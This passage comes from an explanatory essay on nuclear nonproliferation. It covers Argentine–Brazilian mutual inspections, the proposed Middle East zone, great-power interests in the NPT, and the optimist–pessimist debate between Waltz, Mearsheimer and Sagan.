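Sarney could not go much further because of resistance from his armed forces. His successor, Fernando Collor, flew to Cachimbo in September 1990 and threw a spadeful of lime on the test site. Two months later he and Argentina's new president, Carlos Menem, announced a common system of accounting for nuclear material. In July 1991 they signed an agreement in Guadalajara that renounced all nuclear explosives, on the ground that nobody could technically distinguish a peaceful device from a bomb. The agreement also created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear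 Materials, or ABACC.

The experts who drafted the accounting system had expected the Argentine and Brazilian nuclear commissions to inspect each other's plants. Negotiators then realised that a quarrel could start if either country's officials found something odd in the other, so they gave the job to an independent agency, ABACC. Its Argentine inspectors still check Brazilian sites, and its Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones. Many of them work at similar plants the rest of the time, so they know what to look for. ABACC made 114 inspections in 2020, according to Dunlap, and costs about $5 million a year, which the two countries share equally.

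In the model's terms, ABACC made each country more confident in the other and would give each an early warning if the other cheated. But Collor had already stopped the armed forces' secret programme before ABACC started work, so the inspections did not cause his decision. They confirmed it, and probably made it harder for a later government to reverse. This was also a fairly easy case. Goldemberg and colleagues argue that no South American country faces a serious regional threat. If so, arming alone never had a payoff of 4 for either country, and we can learn little from their success about rivals in a real prisoner's dilemma.

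### How much credit the NPT deserves

Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, according to ABACC's chronology. The Treaty of Tlatelolco had taken effect for both in 1994. They had already settled matters between themselves, and Alfonsín had proposed mutual inspections partly to make joining the NPT unnecessary. Perkovich and Choubey attribute the end of the two weapons programmes largely to domestic causes. On this evidence, the two countries seem to have signed the global treaty after they had solved the problem.

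That is probably too harsh, because the NPT's supporters had put pressure on states that stayed outside it. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control sales of nuclear technology, and Canada, one of Argentina's main suppliers, toughened its policy towards states that had not joined the treaty. When the American congressman Paul Findley proposed in 1977 that Argentina and Brazil inspect each other, Brazilian officials dismissed the idea as one citizen's initiative. Argentina's foreign ministry liked it, partly because it might reduce the tension with Canada. Alfonsín, too, wanted to convince other governments as well as Brazil's. *Claves históricas de la identidad nuclear argentino-brasileña* (Mallea, 2025) goes further and gives the NPT a central place in the decisions of the 1960s and 1970s that led to the partnership.

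Argentina and Brazil also accepted IAEA inspections, under an agreement that they and ABACC signed with the agency in December 1991. The IAEA's inspectors took about three years to accept that ABACC could do the job. Pilat argues that bilateral inspections could never fully replace the IAEA's, especially for finding undeclared plants, and notes that the agency's inspections have the NPT's authority behind them. Argentina and Brazil are only a partial counterexample, since they accepted both kinds of inspection.

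The NPT and the export controls around it seem to have made an ambiguous nuclear programme harder to sustain, and the IAEA helped Argentina and Brazil prove that they had given theirs up. The trust between them came mostly from their dam agreement, the Falklands War and the end of military rule. They might well have made peace without the NPT, but they would have had less reason to open their nuclear plants to outsiders.

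### Egypt, Israel and the proposed Middle East zone

Most historians think Israel had its first nuclear weapons by 1967, the year before the NPT opened for signature, though Israel neither confirms nor denies having them. Egypt signed the treaty in 1968 but did not ratify it until 1981, two years after making peace with Israel. Egypt has since kept its commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons, although Israel has never joined the treaty.

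In both tables, a state in Egypt's position scores 0 by abstaining and 1 by arming. If those scores were right for Egypt, it would have armed, but it did not. The peace treaty made Israel's arsenal less threatening, and a weapons programme would have endangered American aid and could have drawn an attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, a few months after Egypt ratified the NPT. Collective restraint has failed because only Egypt holds back, but the two countries have not had a nuclear arms race.

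The tables also fit Israel badly, because they apply to rivals that mainly fear each other's bombs. Goldemberg and colleagues describe Israel's weapons as a guarantee of survival for a country with many hostile neighbours. An Egyptian promise not to build nuclear weapons would not have protected Israel from those neighbours' large conventional armies. If Israel therefore scored mutual abstention at only 1 and arming alone at 4, a penalty would have to exceed 3 to make it prefer mutual abstention.

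Diplomats have discussed a nuclear-free zone in the Middle East at the United Nations since 1974. In 1995, when the NPT's initial 25-year term ended, its members made the treaty permanent and adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East zone free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Arab states and Iran regard that resolution as the basis on which members extended the treaty, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Conference on the Establishment of a Middle East Zone* (2025).

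In 2018 the General Assembly called for a conference every year until the region had a treaty. Israel refused to attend the first five sessions, according to the United Nations' *Conference on Establishing Middle East Zone Free of Nuclear, Other Mass Destruction*. Only Israel and Comoros, of the 24 members, missed the sixth in November 2025, according to UNIDIR's *Sixth Session of the Conference on the Establishment of a Middle East*. By then, the United States was the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states that had never attended. Two months before Oman chaired the seventh session in November 2026, delegates were still examining how a treaty might be structured and enforced, as Tridwip (2026) reported in *Oman pushes for Middle East free of nuclear weapons*.

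The members who do attend want Israel to join the NPT "without delay" as a non-nuclear state and open all its nuclear facilities to inspection, but they have little to offer in return. Argentina and Brazil could trade restraint for restraint because neither had already promised it. Israel's neighbours have promised theirs under the NPT, so Israel benefits whether or not it disarms. They could threaten to withdraw from the treaty, but withdrawal would put them in danger from one another. They did have something to offer in 1995, when other governments wanted their agreement to make the treaty permanent, and they gave it in exchange for a resolution.

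Israel also has grounds for doubting its neighbours' promises. Iraq and Libya, which would both belong to the proposed zone, pursued nuclear weapons while they were parties to the NPT. Even a small doubt about each of the 23 other members adds up to a large doubt about the group. Israel has long held that peace in the region must come before a zone, but its neighbours can reply that its arsenal is one of the obstacles to peace.

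### When a treaty can solve the problem

The model and the two cases suggest that a treaty is most likely to work when the rivals have similar capabilities, each can check on the other, and neither already has the bomb. Two cases cannot show how much each condition matters, especially since Argentina and Brazil met all three and Egypt and Israel did not. Settling old quarrels probably helps too, but it is not enough. Egypt and Israel made peace in 1979, and Israel kept its weapons.

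Mutual nuclear restraint is a fair exchange when rivals have similar capabilities. By the mid-1980s, Argentina and Brazil could both enrich uranium, so each gave up about as much as it gained. A state that is much weaker in conventional forces, or thinks it could become so, gives up more than its rival does by forgoing the bomb. It may need an ally's protection, or limits on its rival's army, before the exchange makes sense.

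Verification lets cautious governments act on their hopes for mutual restraint, but they have to want verification. Two ABACC directors told Dunlap that founding the agency had required compatible technical systems, political and military confidence, and a willingness on both sides to accept strict inspections. Some of the confidence that inspections were supposed to create therefore came before them. One director thought parts of the system could work in the Middle East. The other doubted it, because in South America engineers had come to trust each other before politicians did.

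Mutual restraint is hardest to achieve when one rival already has nuclear weapons. Dunlap considers a copy of ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspection agency, unlikely to succeed where only one side is armed. The armed state would have to give up weapons it already relied on in exchange for a promise its neighbours could later break. South Africa disarmed without a matching promise from its neighbours. According to Goldemberg and colleagues, its white leaders did not want to hand the weapons to a black government.

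## The case that great powers gain most

A penalty can keep two rivals from acquiring nuclear weapons, but some government has to impose it. The United States has usually done so, at times with Soviet help. It has threatened enemies with sanctions and war, and allies with the loss of American protection. It seems unlikely that the United States made so much effort mainly for other countries' sake, and several scholars argue that great powers have the most to lose when nuclear weapons spread.

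### Who loses the option of invading

Scholars had long argued about whether nuclear proliferation makes the world more or less stable. In *Beyond Optimism and Pessimism* (2009), the American political scientist Matthew Kroenig asked which states it hurts. He thinks the answer depends on power projection. A state able to invade a country mostly loses that option once the country has the bomb. States that could never have invaded don't face this loss, and may even be better off because the new arsenal restrains stronger states.

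Power projection normally means using conventional force far from home. Kroenig instead defines it as the ability to fight "a full-scale, conventional, military, ground war" on the other state's territory, near or far (quoted in Chappell 2021, *Literature Review*). The United States can do this in most of the world, but a local power can do it only in its own region. Chappell objects that the definition leaves out air power. Israel could not have occupied Iraq in 1981, but it could bomb an Iraqi reactor, and such airstrikes would have been much more dangerous if Iraq had had nuclear weapons.

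By Chappell's count, Kroenig gives five reasons for powerful states to fear a new nuclear arsenal. They can no longer freely use force against its owner, and their threats are less effective. The arsenal may also destabilise the region, weaken their alliances and start an arms race. But instability and arms races probably hurt the neighbours more than a distant power, so only some of these reasons apply more to strong states than to weak ones.

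The table covers a hypothetical case in which Iraq finished a bomb before it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. It includes both the harms Kroenig describes and the danger the treaty's defenders stress, which is attack by the new nuclear state.

| | Could it invade Iraq? | What it loses | What it might gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (distant great power) | Yes | The option of invading, and influence in the region | Nothing |
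| Iran (adjacent rival) | Yes, at great cost | The option of invading, and safety from attack | Fewer American forces nearby |
| Kuwait (adjacent weak state) | No | Safety from attack, and perhaps its rescuers | Nothing |
| Uruguay (distant small state) | No | Almost nothing | A slight check on American intervention |

An Iraqi bomb would have hurt Iran in both ways. Iran had fought Iraq on the ground for eight years, so it counts as a local power under Kroenig's definition, and it was within easy reach of an Iraqi bomb. Even if Kroenig is right about power projection, the state that loses most from proliferation may be a neighbour without nuclear weapons.

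Kuwait only partly fits Kroenig's argument. Iraq's conventional army overran it in about two days, so a bomb would have added little to Iraq's power to conquer it. Kroenig expects weak states to lose less from proliferation for this reason. But an American-led coalition drove the Iraqis out in 1991, and a nuclear-armed Iraq might have kept that coalition away. The United States would then have lost some influence and access to oil, while Kuwait would have lost its independence. American freedom to intervene was therefore worth more to Kuwait, for its size, than to the United States. The same freedom harmed Panama's government, which American troops had overthrown a few months before Iraq invaded Kuwait.

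It is uncertain how much a few bombs would restrain the United States. Kroenig has written that a nuclear-armed Iran could make any American president reconsider an operation in the Middle East by saying that it threatened Iran's vital interests. In *What Leverage Does a Nuke Earn Iran?*, Farley agrees when the operation would lead to Iran's destruction, but doubts that the claim holds in general.

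Some officials in other countries share Kroenig's view. Chappell quotes K. Sundarji, a former head of India's army, who said the lesson of the 1991 war was "don't mess with the United States without nuclear weapons". North Korea's state news agency has pointed to the fall of Saddam Hussein in Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi in Libya, both of whom had given up nuclear programmes. Since 2003 the United States has attacked Iraq, Libya and Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons, but not North Korea. However, it had not attacked North Korea in the fifty years before the first North Korean nuclear test either, probably because North Korean artillery could hit Seoul.

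In a later article, *Force or Friendship?*, Kroenig compared two explanations of how great powers responded to proliferation between 1945 and 2000. One is that they oppose their enemies getting the bomb and worry less about their friends. The other, based on power projection, is that they oppose the bomb in any state they could otherwise use force against, friendly or not, and are more likely to help states they couldn't use force against. He found some support for both, but significantly more for the second.

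This is good evidence of what great powers want but weaker evidence of who gains most, because small states that feared a neighbour's bomb usually had no means of stopping it. They could propose resolutions, as Ireland did while the United States was still opposed.

### Two superpowers as a cartel

Critics have long called the NPT a nuclear cartel, likening the nuclear states to sellers who agree to keep prices high and newcomers out. Diplomats prefer to call it a grand bargain, in which non-nuclear states gave up the bomb in return for civilian technology and eventual disarmament. Coe and Vaynman (2015) combined the two views in a game-theoretic model.

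Most states in the model prefer a world where nobody else gets the bomb to one where many states do, and they comply willingly. A few want it whatever the consequences. The superpowers can coerce those few, but doing so is a heavy burden. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that stopping one determined state is a burden of 2 units, and that a world without new nuclear states is a benefit of 20 to the superpowers together. If five states insist on the bomb, the superpowers will accept a burden of 10 to stop them all, but if fifty insist, the burden rises to 100 and the superpowers give up. Coercion is therefore worthwhile only if most states comply without it.

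The states willing to forgo the bomb also depend on the superpowers' coercion, because their restraint looks foolish if a neighbour can arm without being punished. If the superpowers let the five unwilling states build the bomb, some of those states' neighbours would want it too. Once more than ten states insisted on having it, the burden of enforcement would outweigh its benefits.

The superpowers also had to cooperate. If Washington kept its allies from getting nuclear weapons while Moscow armed its own, the United States would bear the burden of a policy that mainly helped the Soviet Union. According to Global Security Review, which quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, American officials planned to offer Moscow a deal in which each side would be responsible for keeping its own allies non-nuclear. Coe and Vaynman call this cooperation collusion because the superpowers partly hid it and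 because other states bore some of the burden.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the superpowers could have pushed for a treaty in the 1950s but still saw advantages in letting certain allies have the bomb. Both changed their minds after France and China acquired nuclear weapons and became much less obedient. Coe and Vaynman document how the superpowers then pressed other governments to join the NPT, reacted to suspicious activity, and refused to shelter states that wanted the bomb. The data set they compiled of superpower reactions to states that failed to join or comply supported their model's predictions. They conclude that the limits have substantially reduced proliferation.

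Historians have found many exceptions. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), a set of expert reviews, the historian Leopoldo Nuti argues that the superpowers came together because each could now destroy the other, and that Moscow cared above all about West Germany. He cites research by Balazs Szalontai, who found that a Soviet diplomat described the treaty as directed against West Germany and thought an Indian or Pakistani bomb "would not cause any serious international tension". When India tested a device in 1974, the Soviet Union did not criticise it.

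Washington made exceptions too. It needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said at the time that the United States still objected to the Pakistani nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". The forum also covers work by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, who found that when the United States failed to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from developing nuclear weapons, it pressed them to keep the weapons secret and untested. They regard this as a continuation of American nonproliferation policy. Nuti thinks it shows that the United States gave the Cold War priority over nonproliferation.

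The superpowers enforced the rules most strictly where a new bomb would have endangered or inconvenienced them. They gave Pakistan little protection against India's bomb, although South Asia would have been a good place to enforce the rules if their aim had been to protect threatened neighbours. A regional rival therefore cannot count on the superpowers for protection, but it benefits when a great power happens to fear the same arsenal.

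Superpower cooperation against proliferation has since weakened. *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), published by the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, argues that non-proliferation has safeguarded the superpowers' dominance for decades. Yet Russia and China now obstruct action against North Korea and Iran, which they once helped to restrain. Russia has bought weapons from both for its war in Ukraine, and China buys much of its oil from Iran. The Quincy Institute regards this obstruction as short-sighted, since nuclear weapons could eventually spread to American allies near Russia and China. The obstruction is also roughly what Kroenig's theory predicts, because an arsenal that mostly restrains the United States can benefit its rivals, so the great powers do not all gain from the same limits on proliferation.

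### What the United States wanted

Francis Gavin, an American historian, believes that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has been a main aim of American strategy since 1945, alongside containing the Soviet Union and opening up the world economy. In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), he uses "inhibition" for all efforts to slow, halt or reverse proliferation, or to limit the damage when it happens. These efforts include treaties, promises of protection, sanctions and preventive attack. In his view, the NPT is one of many tools the United States uses for this purpose.

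Gavin argues that Washington made these efforts to protect itself from nuclear attack and preserve its freedom of action. He does not think it was mainly trying to provide a public good. Maddux quotes him describing global security as at most one of the "welcome by-products" of American policy towards Iran.

In *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), Gavin points out that the United States has faced almost no danger of conquest since its civil war, yet has relied on nuclear weapons more than any other country. He attributes this reliance to the country's wish to escape vulnerability and keep its freedom of action. A country that no foreign army can reach has an unusually large interest in preventing the spread of a weapon that could reach it. Saudi Arabia, by contrast, would still have to worry about Iranian missiles and drones if nobody had nuclear weapons.

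Gavin also doubts that the superpowers took their side of the grand bargain very seriously. In Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015), *Forum, No. 8*, he notes that extending a nuclear guarantee to an ally required the United States to have more nuclear forces, which made disarmament harder. Eliza Gheorghe, a reviewer in the same forum, cites the historian Dane Swango's finding that the promise of civilian technology mostly continued what Washington was already doing. If they are right, the United States gave up fairly little in return for other states' restraint, at least from those that needed no guarantee.

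Gavin's reviewers suspect that he fits too much into one strategy. Julia Macdonald wonders what would fall outside it, since Gavin counts even American nuclear weapons stationed in allied countries as a means of preventing proliferation. Elisabeth Roehrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, points out that officials under President Johnson already claimed that every administration since 1945 had opposed proliferation. They left out Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that spread civilian nuclear technology around the world.

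Even if Gavin is right about American motives, we cannot infer from them who gained most. A factory owner may build a flood wall only to protect the factory, yet the poor family in the cottage next door may have more to lose from a flood. But the owner will build the wall where the factory needs it, and the family has no say in whether the owner maintains it.

### West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan

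American pressure on allies is the best evidence that the United States wanted to do more than keep nuclear weapons from its enemies. *Friendly Proliferation* (Chevreuil, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the United States protects an ally and the ally explicitly renounces nuclear weapons. Some allies were harder to satisfy with this arrangement.

West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil, but it sought access to them in other ways, including a joint project with France and Italy. It signed the NPT in November 1969. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy's study of West German policy from 1954 to 1969, concludes that a promise of protection may not be enough to stop an ally from seeking nuclear weapons, and that the protector may also have to threaten to withdraw it.

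South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States had withdrawn one of its two divisions from the country. It also arranged to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the financing of South Korea's reactors and its wider relationship with the United States, and South Korea cancelled it in 1976. Taiwan gave up similar work under American pressure in the 1970s but later resumed it. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected to the United States with evidence of the work, and the United States made Taiwan close its largest research reactor.

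Chatham House's *Why America may be triggering a new era of nuclear proliferation* (2025) calls the American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan "decisive". It probably was, because both depended on the United States for their survival. The same methods worked less well elsewhere. Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, reviews the South Korean case alongside Iran, Pakistan and a West German sale to Brazil, and thinks optimism about America's ability to persuade other countries is misplaced.

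On the simplest reading of these cases, the United States gained from its allies' restraint and the allies lost. Kroenig's theory explains only part of this. The United States was able to fight a ground war in South Korea, but it did not want to fight its own ally and had more reason to fear losing control of it. War on the Rocks, an American defence website, argues that an ally with its own bomb can pull Washington into a crisis, for example by provoking an enemy and expecting help, or by prompting Russia, China or North Korea to attack the ally's weapons programme.

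The treaty's defenders would point out that such an attack would have hurt the ally far more than it hurt the United States. China might well have attacked Taiwan to stop it from building a bomb. The allies also gained from each other's restraint. South Korea could want its own bomb and still be safer if neither it nor Japan had one than if both did, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Still, coerced governments may have judged their own interests correctly. South Korea accepted limits in the 1970s partly to keep American protection, and thirty years later North Korea had the bomb. Whether South Korea gained depends almost entirely on whether the United States would fight for it. Bell and colleagues (2023) argue that American non-proliferation policy is becoming less effective, and that the United States will have to "pay more" for the restraint it wants. If so, allies could get a better deal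 than in the 1970s, or decide that no offer is good enough.

### What the cost of enforcement proves

The United States has paid more than any other country to stop proliferation, but this may not mean that it gains most. Two American economists, Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser, gave a reason for doubt in 1966, when they tried to explain why the larger members of NATO spent a larger share of their income on defence than the smaller ones did. They argued that a large state often values a shared benefit enough to pay for it alone, which leaves the small states little reason to add anything.

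Suppose that stopping proliferation costs $10 billion a year. Stopping it is worth $30 billion a year to a large state with an annual income of $25 trillion, and $1 billion to each of a hundred small states with incomes of $50 billion. The large state pays, because it would rather spend $10 billion than lose $30 billion. No small state would pay alone. The large state's net gain is $20 billion, or 0.08 per cent of its income. Each small state gains 2 per cent of its income without paying, which is 25 times the large state's gain as a share of income.

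Now suppose that stopping proliferation is worth only $10 million to each small state, or 0.02 per cent of its income. The large state still pays the whole bill, but it now gains four times as much as a small state relative to its size. Because the large state pays in both cases, American spending shows that the United States has a large absolute stake, but not which states gain most relative to their size.

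Olson and Zeckhauser's argument applies to benefits that everyone shares, such as a smaller risk of nuclear war. But the freedom to invade Iraq belongs mainly to the United States. If Washington was paying for that freedom, as Gavin's account partly suggests, then some of its spending bought the means to coerce small states, and they were not getting a free ride on that part.

Small states do not always leave the effort to large ones. In *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, Niou and Zeigler modelled alliances whose members distrust each other and found that instability in them leads weaker members to commit a larger share of their resources than stronger ones. Non-nuclear rivals are not quite allies, but they too must cooperate with a state they distrust. Their contribution rarely appears in a budget, because it consists mainly of giving up the bomb and letting inspectors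 in.

### Where both views can be true

Both views can be true, because they apply best to different non-nuclear states. Saudi Arabia could not invade Iran, so an Iranian bomb would not take away that option, but it would endanger Saudi cities and might make the United States more reluctant to defend Saudi Arabia. Both countries gain from Iran's restraint. The United States may well gain more in absolute terms, and Saudi Arabia more relative to its size.

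Iran's position supports the critics because it already has nuclear-armed enemies. Limiting proliferation gives the United States more freedom of action, but much of that gain reduces Iran's security. Iran would benefit overall only if it feared a Saudi bomb more than an American attack.

States with no serious rival, such as Ghana and Uruguay, have little at stake on either view, since they are unlikely targets of a new nuclear state or an American invasion. Kroenig's theory is a useful warning against assuming that they gain much from limiting proliferation.

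How much a small state in a dangerous region gains from limiting proliferation depends largely on whether American forces are more likely to defend it or to attack it. That can change, as it did for Iran, which was an American ally until 1979 and got its first research reactor from the United States.

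## The case that more nuclear states could bring stability

Some political scientists think that a threatened state that cannot count on American forces should, in certain cases, build its own bomb. In their view, a non-nuclear state that keeps its promise under the NPT gives up the best protection it could have, and its region may lose a source of peace. Scholars have long argued about the danger of proliferation, which most public discussion takes for granted, as Knopf (2002) points out in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*. "Proliferation optimists" expect the spread of nuclear weapons to do little harm or even some good, while "proliferation pessimists" expect bad outcomes.

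The optimists' main idea is older than the treaty. Sokolski's *Should We Let the Bomb Spread?* (2016) traces it to French and American thinking in the late 1950s about finite deterrence, the idea that a few bombs are enough to deter an attack. This idea suited France, which wanted a bomb of its own.

### Waltz's argument for a slow spread

Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international politics, made the idea famous. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he pointed out that the great powers had avoided a general war since 1945, and that nobody had used a nuclear weapon since a second country acquired one. He found it odd to expect new nuclear states to do to each other what the old ones had not done.

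His reasoning starts from the difference between defence and deterrence. A country defends itself by making an attack hard to win, but it deters by threatening to punish the attacker, even one that wins. Governments have often gone to war on a fair chance of victory because any defeat would be distant and bearable. But a country with nuclear weapons can destroy its attacker's cities even while losing the war.

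Retaliation therefore only has to be possible. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American air commanders promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest. Suppose a small state has ten warheads and its enemy has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one warhead survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. Even if the enemy has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, that probability is nearly 10 per cent, and Waltz thinks no sane government would take that chance with its capital.

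On this reasoning, a small arsenal is enough to deter an attack. Waltz imagines a minor power with ten real weapons and ten dummies, which lets other countries believe it has more. Warheads are small and easy to move, and he asks why a state could not hide a bomb if everyone believes terrorists could. Few warheads need to survive an attack, because people live close together. He notes, for example, that more than a quarter of Egyptians lived in four cities.

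A small state's threat may also be easier to believe than a superpower's. Europeans wondered whether Washington would sacrifice American cities for theirs, but a small country about to lose everything has much less reason to hold back.

Waltz's argument requires only that leaders dislike catastrophic risks, not that they be wise or even particularly rational. His examples are Idi Amin of Uganda, who stopped provoking Britain once it looked as if British troops might come, and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who let other Arab leaders mediate after clashes with Egypt in 1977. He also thinks the prospect of immediate mass death in Germany would almost surely have deterred Hitler in the 1930s.

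Waltz preferred a gradual spread of nuclear weapons to either a rapid spread or none. He thought sudden changes were unsettling, whereas a gradual spread would give each new owner and its rivals time to learn what the weapons could and could not do. Thirty-five years into the nuclear age, he counted seven nuclear-armed states and expected that there would some day be "ten or twelve or eighteen".

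Waltz expects nuclear weapons to save small states money, whereas the treaty's defenders hold that a regional arms race would ruin them. He argues that a country able to destroy its enemy's main cities gains nothing from being able to destroy them twice, so it doesn't need to match the enemy's warheads, and perhaps not its conventional forces either. He thought a Pakistani bomb would be an alternative to a "ruinous conventional race with India".

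Waltz also doubted that punishing every new nuclear state was the best way to discourage others. He had Argentina and Brazil in mind. If the United States tolerated Pakistan's bomb, a government considering nuclear weapons elsewhere would learn that its rival could follow without opposition. In the game between two rivals, this removes most of the reward for arming alone, because the other state soon arms too.

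Waltz concedes that an arsenal does not protect disputed land, since nobody believes that a government would risk destruction for it. Israeli bombs, for example, could protect Tel Aviv but not the West Bank. He also concedes that nuclear weapons could make wars more intense "at the local and not at the global level", and that a desperate small state might destroy itself by using them. He therefore agrees with the treaty's defenders that the added danger is mostly local, but disagrees with them about whether fewer wars would make up for it.

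The long peace is weaker evidence than it looks. Waltz himself credited it to both nuclear weapons and the division of the world between two superpowers, and that division ended in 1991. Cimbala (2017) argues in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century* that a world of several regional nuclear rivalries would differ from the Cold War and might be unmanageable.

### Counting unequal pairs

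In *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982) model how likely a conflict between two states is to turn nuclear. They assume that it may if only one side has the bomb, but is unlikely to if both do, because each fears retaliation. In their model, as more states get the bomb, the chance of a conflict turning nuclear first rises and then falls, reaching zero when every state has it.

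If *n* of the world's 195 states have nuclear weapons, there are *n* × (195 − *n*) pairs of states in which only one has them.

| Nuclear-armed states | Unequal pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (today) | 1,674 | 9% |
| 18 | 3,186 | 17% |
| 40 | 6,200 | 33% |
| 97 | 9,506 | 50% |
| 186 | 1,674 | 9% |
| 195 | 0 | 0% |

A tenth nuclear state would match the existing nine but gain an advantage over the other 185 states. If every pair of states were equally likely to fight, the danger from such imbalances would rise until about half the world's states had nuclear weapons, and would return to today's level only when 186 had them.

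Most pairs of states never come close to fighting, however, which is why Bueno de Mesquita and Riker favour *selective* proliferation, to non-nuclear states that face nuclear-armed enemies. This works well if the new nuclear state has only one enemy, but any other non-nuclear enemies would then face a nuclear-armed enemy themselves. For example, an Iranian bomb would reduce Iran's disadvantage against Israel but put Saudi Arabia at the same disadvantage against Iran.

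The result also depends heavily on the assumption that two nuclear states will not use their weapons on each other. Suppose that a conflict between them is a tenth as likely to turn nuclear as an unequal one. If conflicts stayed as frequent as before, a world of 195 nuclear states would then be slightly more dangerous than the present one. (Optimists would reply that conflicts would become rarer, but that is Waltz's claim and needs its own evidence.)

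History gives the model some support. Japan, the only country to suffer a nuclear attack, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate in 1945. But the United States later lost a war in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union lost one in Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons against enemies that had none. If conflicts in which only one side has nuclear weapons rarely turn nuclear, arming the other side prevents few nuclear attacks.

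### Mearsheimer on Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up, almost 4,000 of its nuclear weapons were in Ukraine. By May 1992 Ukraine had sent the tactical ones, meant for the battlefield, to Russia, but 1,656 strategic weapons remained. Mearsheimer (1993), in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, argued that Ukraine should keep them because it had no other way to deter Russia. Russia was about three times as powerful by measures such as population and industrial output, so he expected Ukraine's army to eventually lose a war against it, and he thought no Western country would seriously promise to defend Ukraine.

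Mearsheimer tested the idea against a hypothetical surprise attack that destroyed all of Ukraine's bombers and 90 per cent of its 176 long-range missiles. The 18 remaining missiles would carry 128 warheads. If only a tenth of those got through, 13 would hit Russian cities. The weakness in this argument is that Ukraine apparently could not launch the missiles without Moscow, although it was developing its own command system. In effect, Mearsheimer was recommending that Ukraine turn an inherited stockpile into a working deterrent, and he thought the Russians would consider an attack too risky in the meantime.

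Mearsheimer was more cautious than Waltz about proliferation. He wanted every European great power, including in his view Germany and Ukraine, to have a secure arsenal, and every minor power to have none. Small countries might be unable to protect their weapons, which would tempt an enemy to strike first, and each additional owner would add to the risk of accident, theft or an irrational decision. His rule would therefore deny nuclear weapons to some of the states with most to fear, such as Estonia, which also borders Russia.

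He called nuclear deterrence a "Faustian bargain", worth making only because the alternative was a fair chance of a terrible conventional war. He also predicted that Ukraine would keep its weapons whatever other countries did, but it gave them up. His warning about Russia has held up much better, since Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a much larger invasion in 2022.

### Sagan on the organisations that hold the weapons

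Waltz and Mearsheimer mostly treat a state as a single careful person. In *More Will Be Worse*, the American political scientist Scott Sagan replies with organisation theory, which studies how large bodies such as companies and armies behave. He accepts that leaders do not want a nuclear war. But armies follow routines that are slow to change, focus on narrow goals, and contain units that compete for money and status, so an air force's interests may differ from the country's.

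According to Knopf, optimists and pessimists agree on what stable deterrence requires: nobody attacks a new arsenal while its owner is still building it, enough weapons can survive a first strike, and nobody sets one off by accident or without permission. Waltz expects states to meet these requirements because they have strong reasons to. Sagan examined the record of the United States, a hard test for his own theory because American civilians have unusually firm control over a professional military.

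Senior American officers pressed for preventive war against the Soviet Union well after it had the bomb. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining wrote of a coming "national crisis" and urged his colleagues to be ready for decisions that might lead to general war. The next year a study group in effect advised President Eisenhower to start the war before Soviet forces grew too strong. Eisenhower refused. He asked a group of officers, "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" The Joint Chiefs of Staff also favoured attacking China's nuclear sites in the 1960s, and civilians again decided against it. Sagan worries that many new nuclear states are run by soldiers, or by civilians too weak to overrule their military.

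He found that the American military had resisted some of the measures that made its arsenal able to survive an attack. In the 1950s the air force planned to send its bombers in a crisis to crowded overseas bases that a Soviet strike could have destroyed. Civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, got the plan changed only by appealing to the superiors of the officers responsible. Navy leaders wanted to spend money on ships rather than on the submarine-launched missile, which became the hardest part of the arsenal to destroy.

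Sagan's point about routines also weakens the estimate of a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten warheads would survive, because that estimate assumed the enemy had to find each one separately. An army that guards every warhead in the same way, with the same fences and the same kind of truck, may reveal all ten at once.

Sokolski credits Sagan with documenting many accidents and close calls in the American arsenal. Even if each nuclear-armed state had only a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of setting off a weapon by mistake (an invented figure), nine states would have a 36 per cent chance of at least one such explosion in fifty years. For eighteen states, the top of Waltz's range, the chance would be 59 per cent. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once.

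### Where each side is weak

Sagan shows that generals wanted preventive war, but acknowledges that he does not show one nearly happened. Waltz knew of one preventive strike, Israel's on an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* covers more than ten military strikes on nuclear programmes, many of which were officially peaceful and under international inspection. This seems to weaken Waltz's case, but some of the attacks were between states already at war, such as Iran and Iraq in the 1980s, which might have bombed each other's reactors anyway. Such strikes also rarely led to anything larger, although the attacks on Iran in 2026 make that less reassuring.

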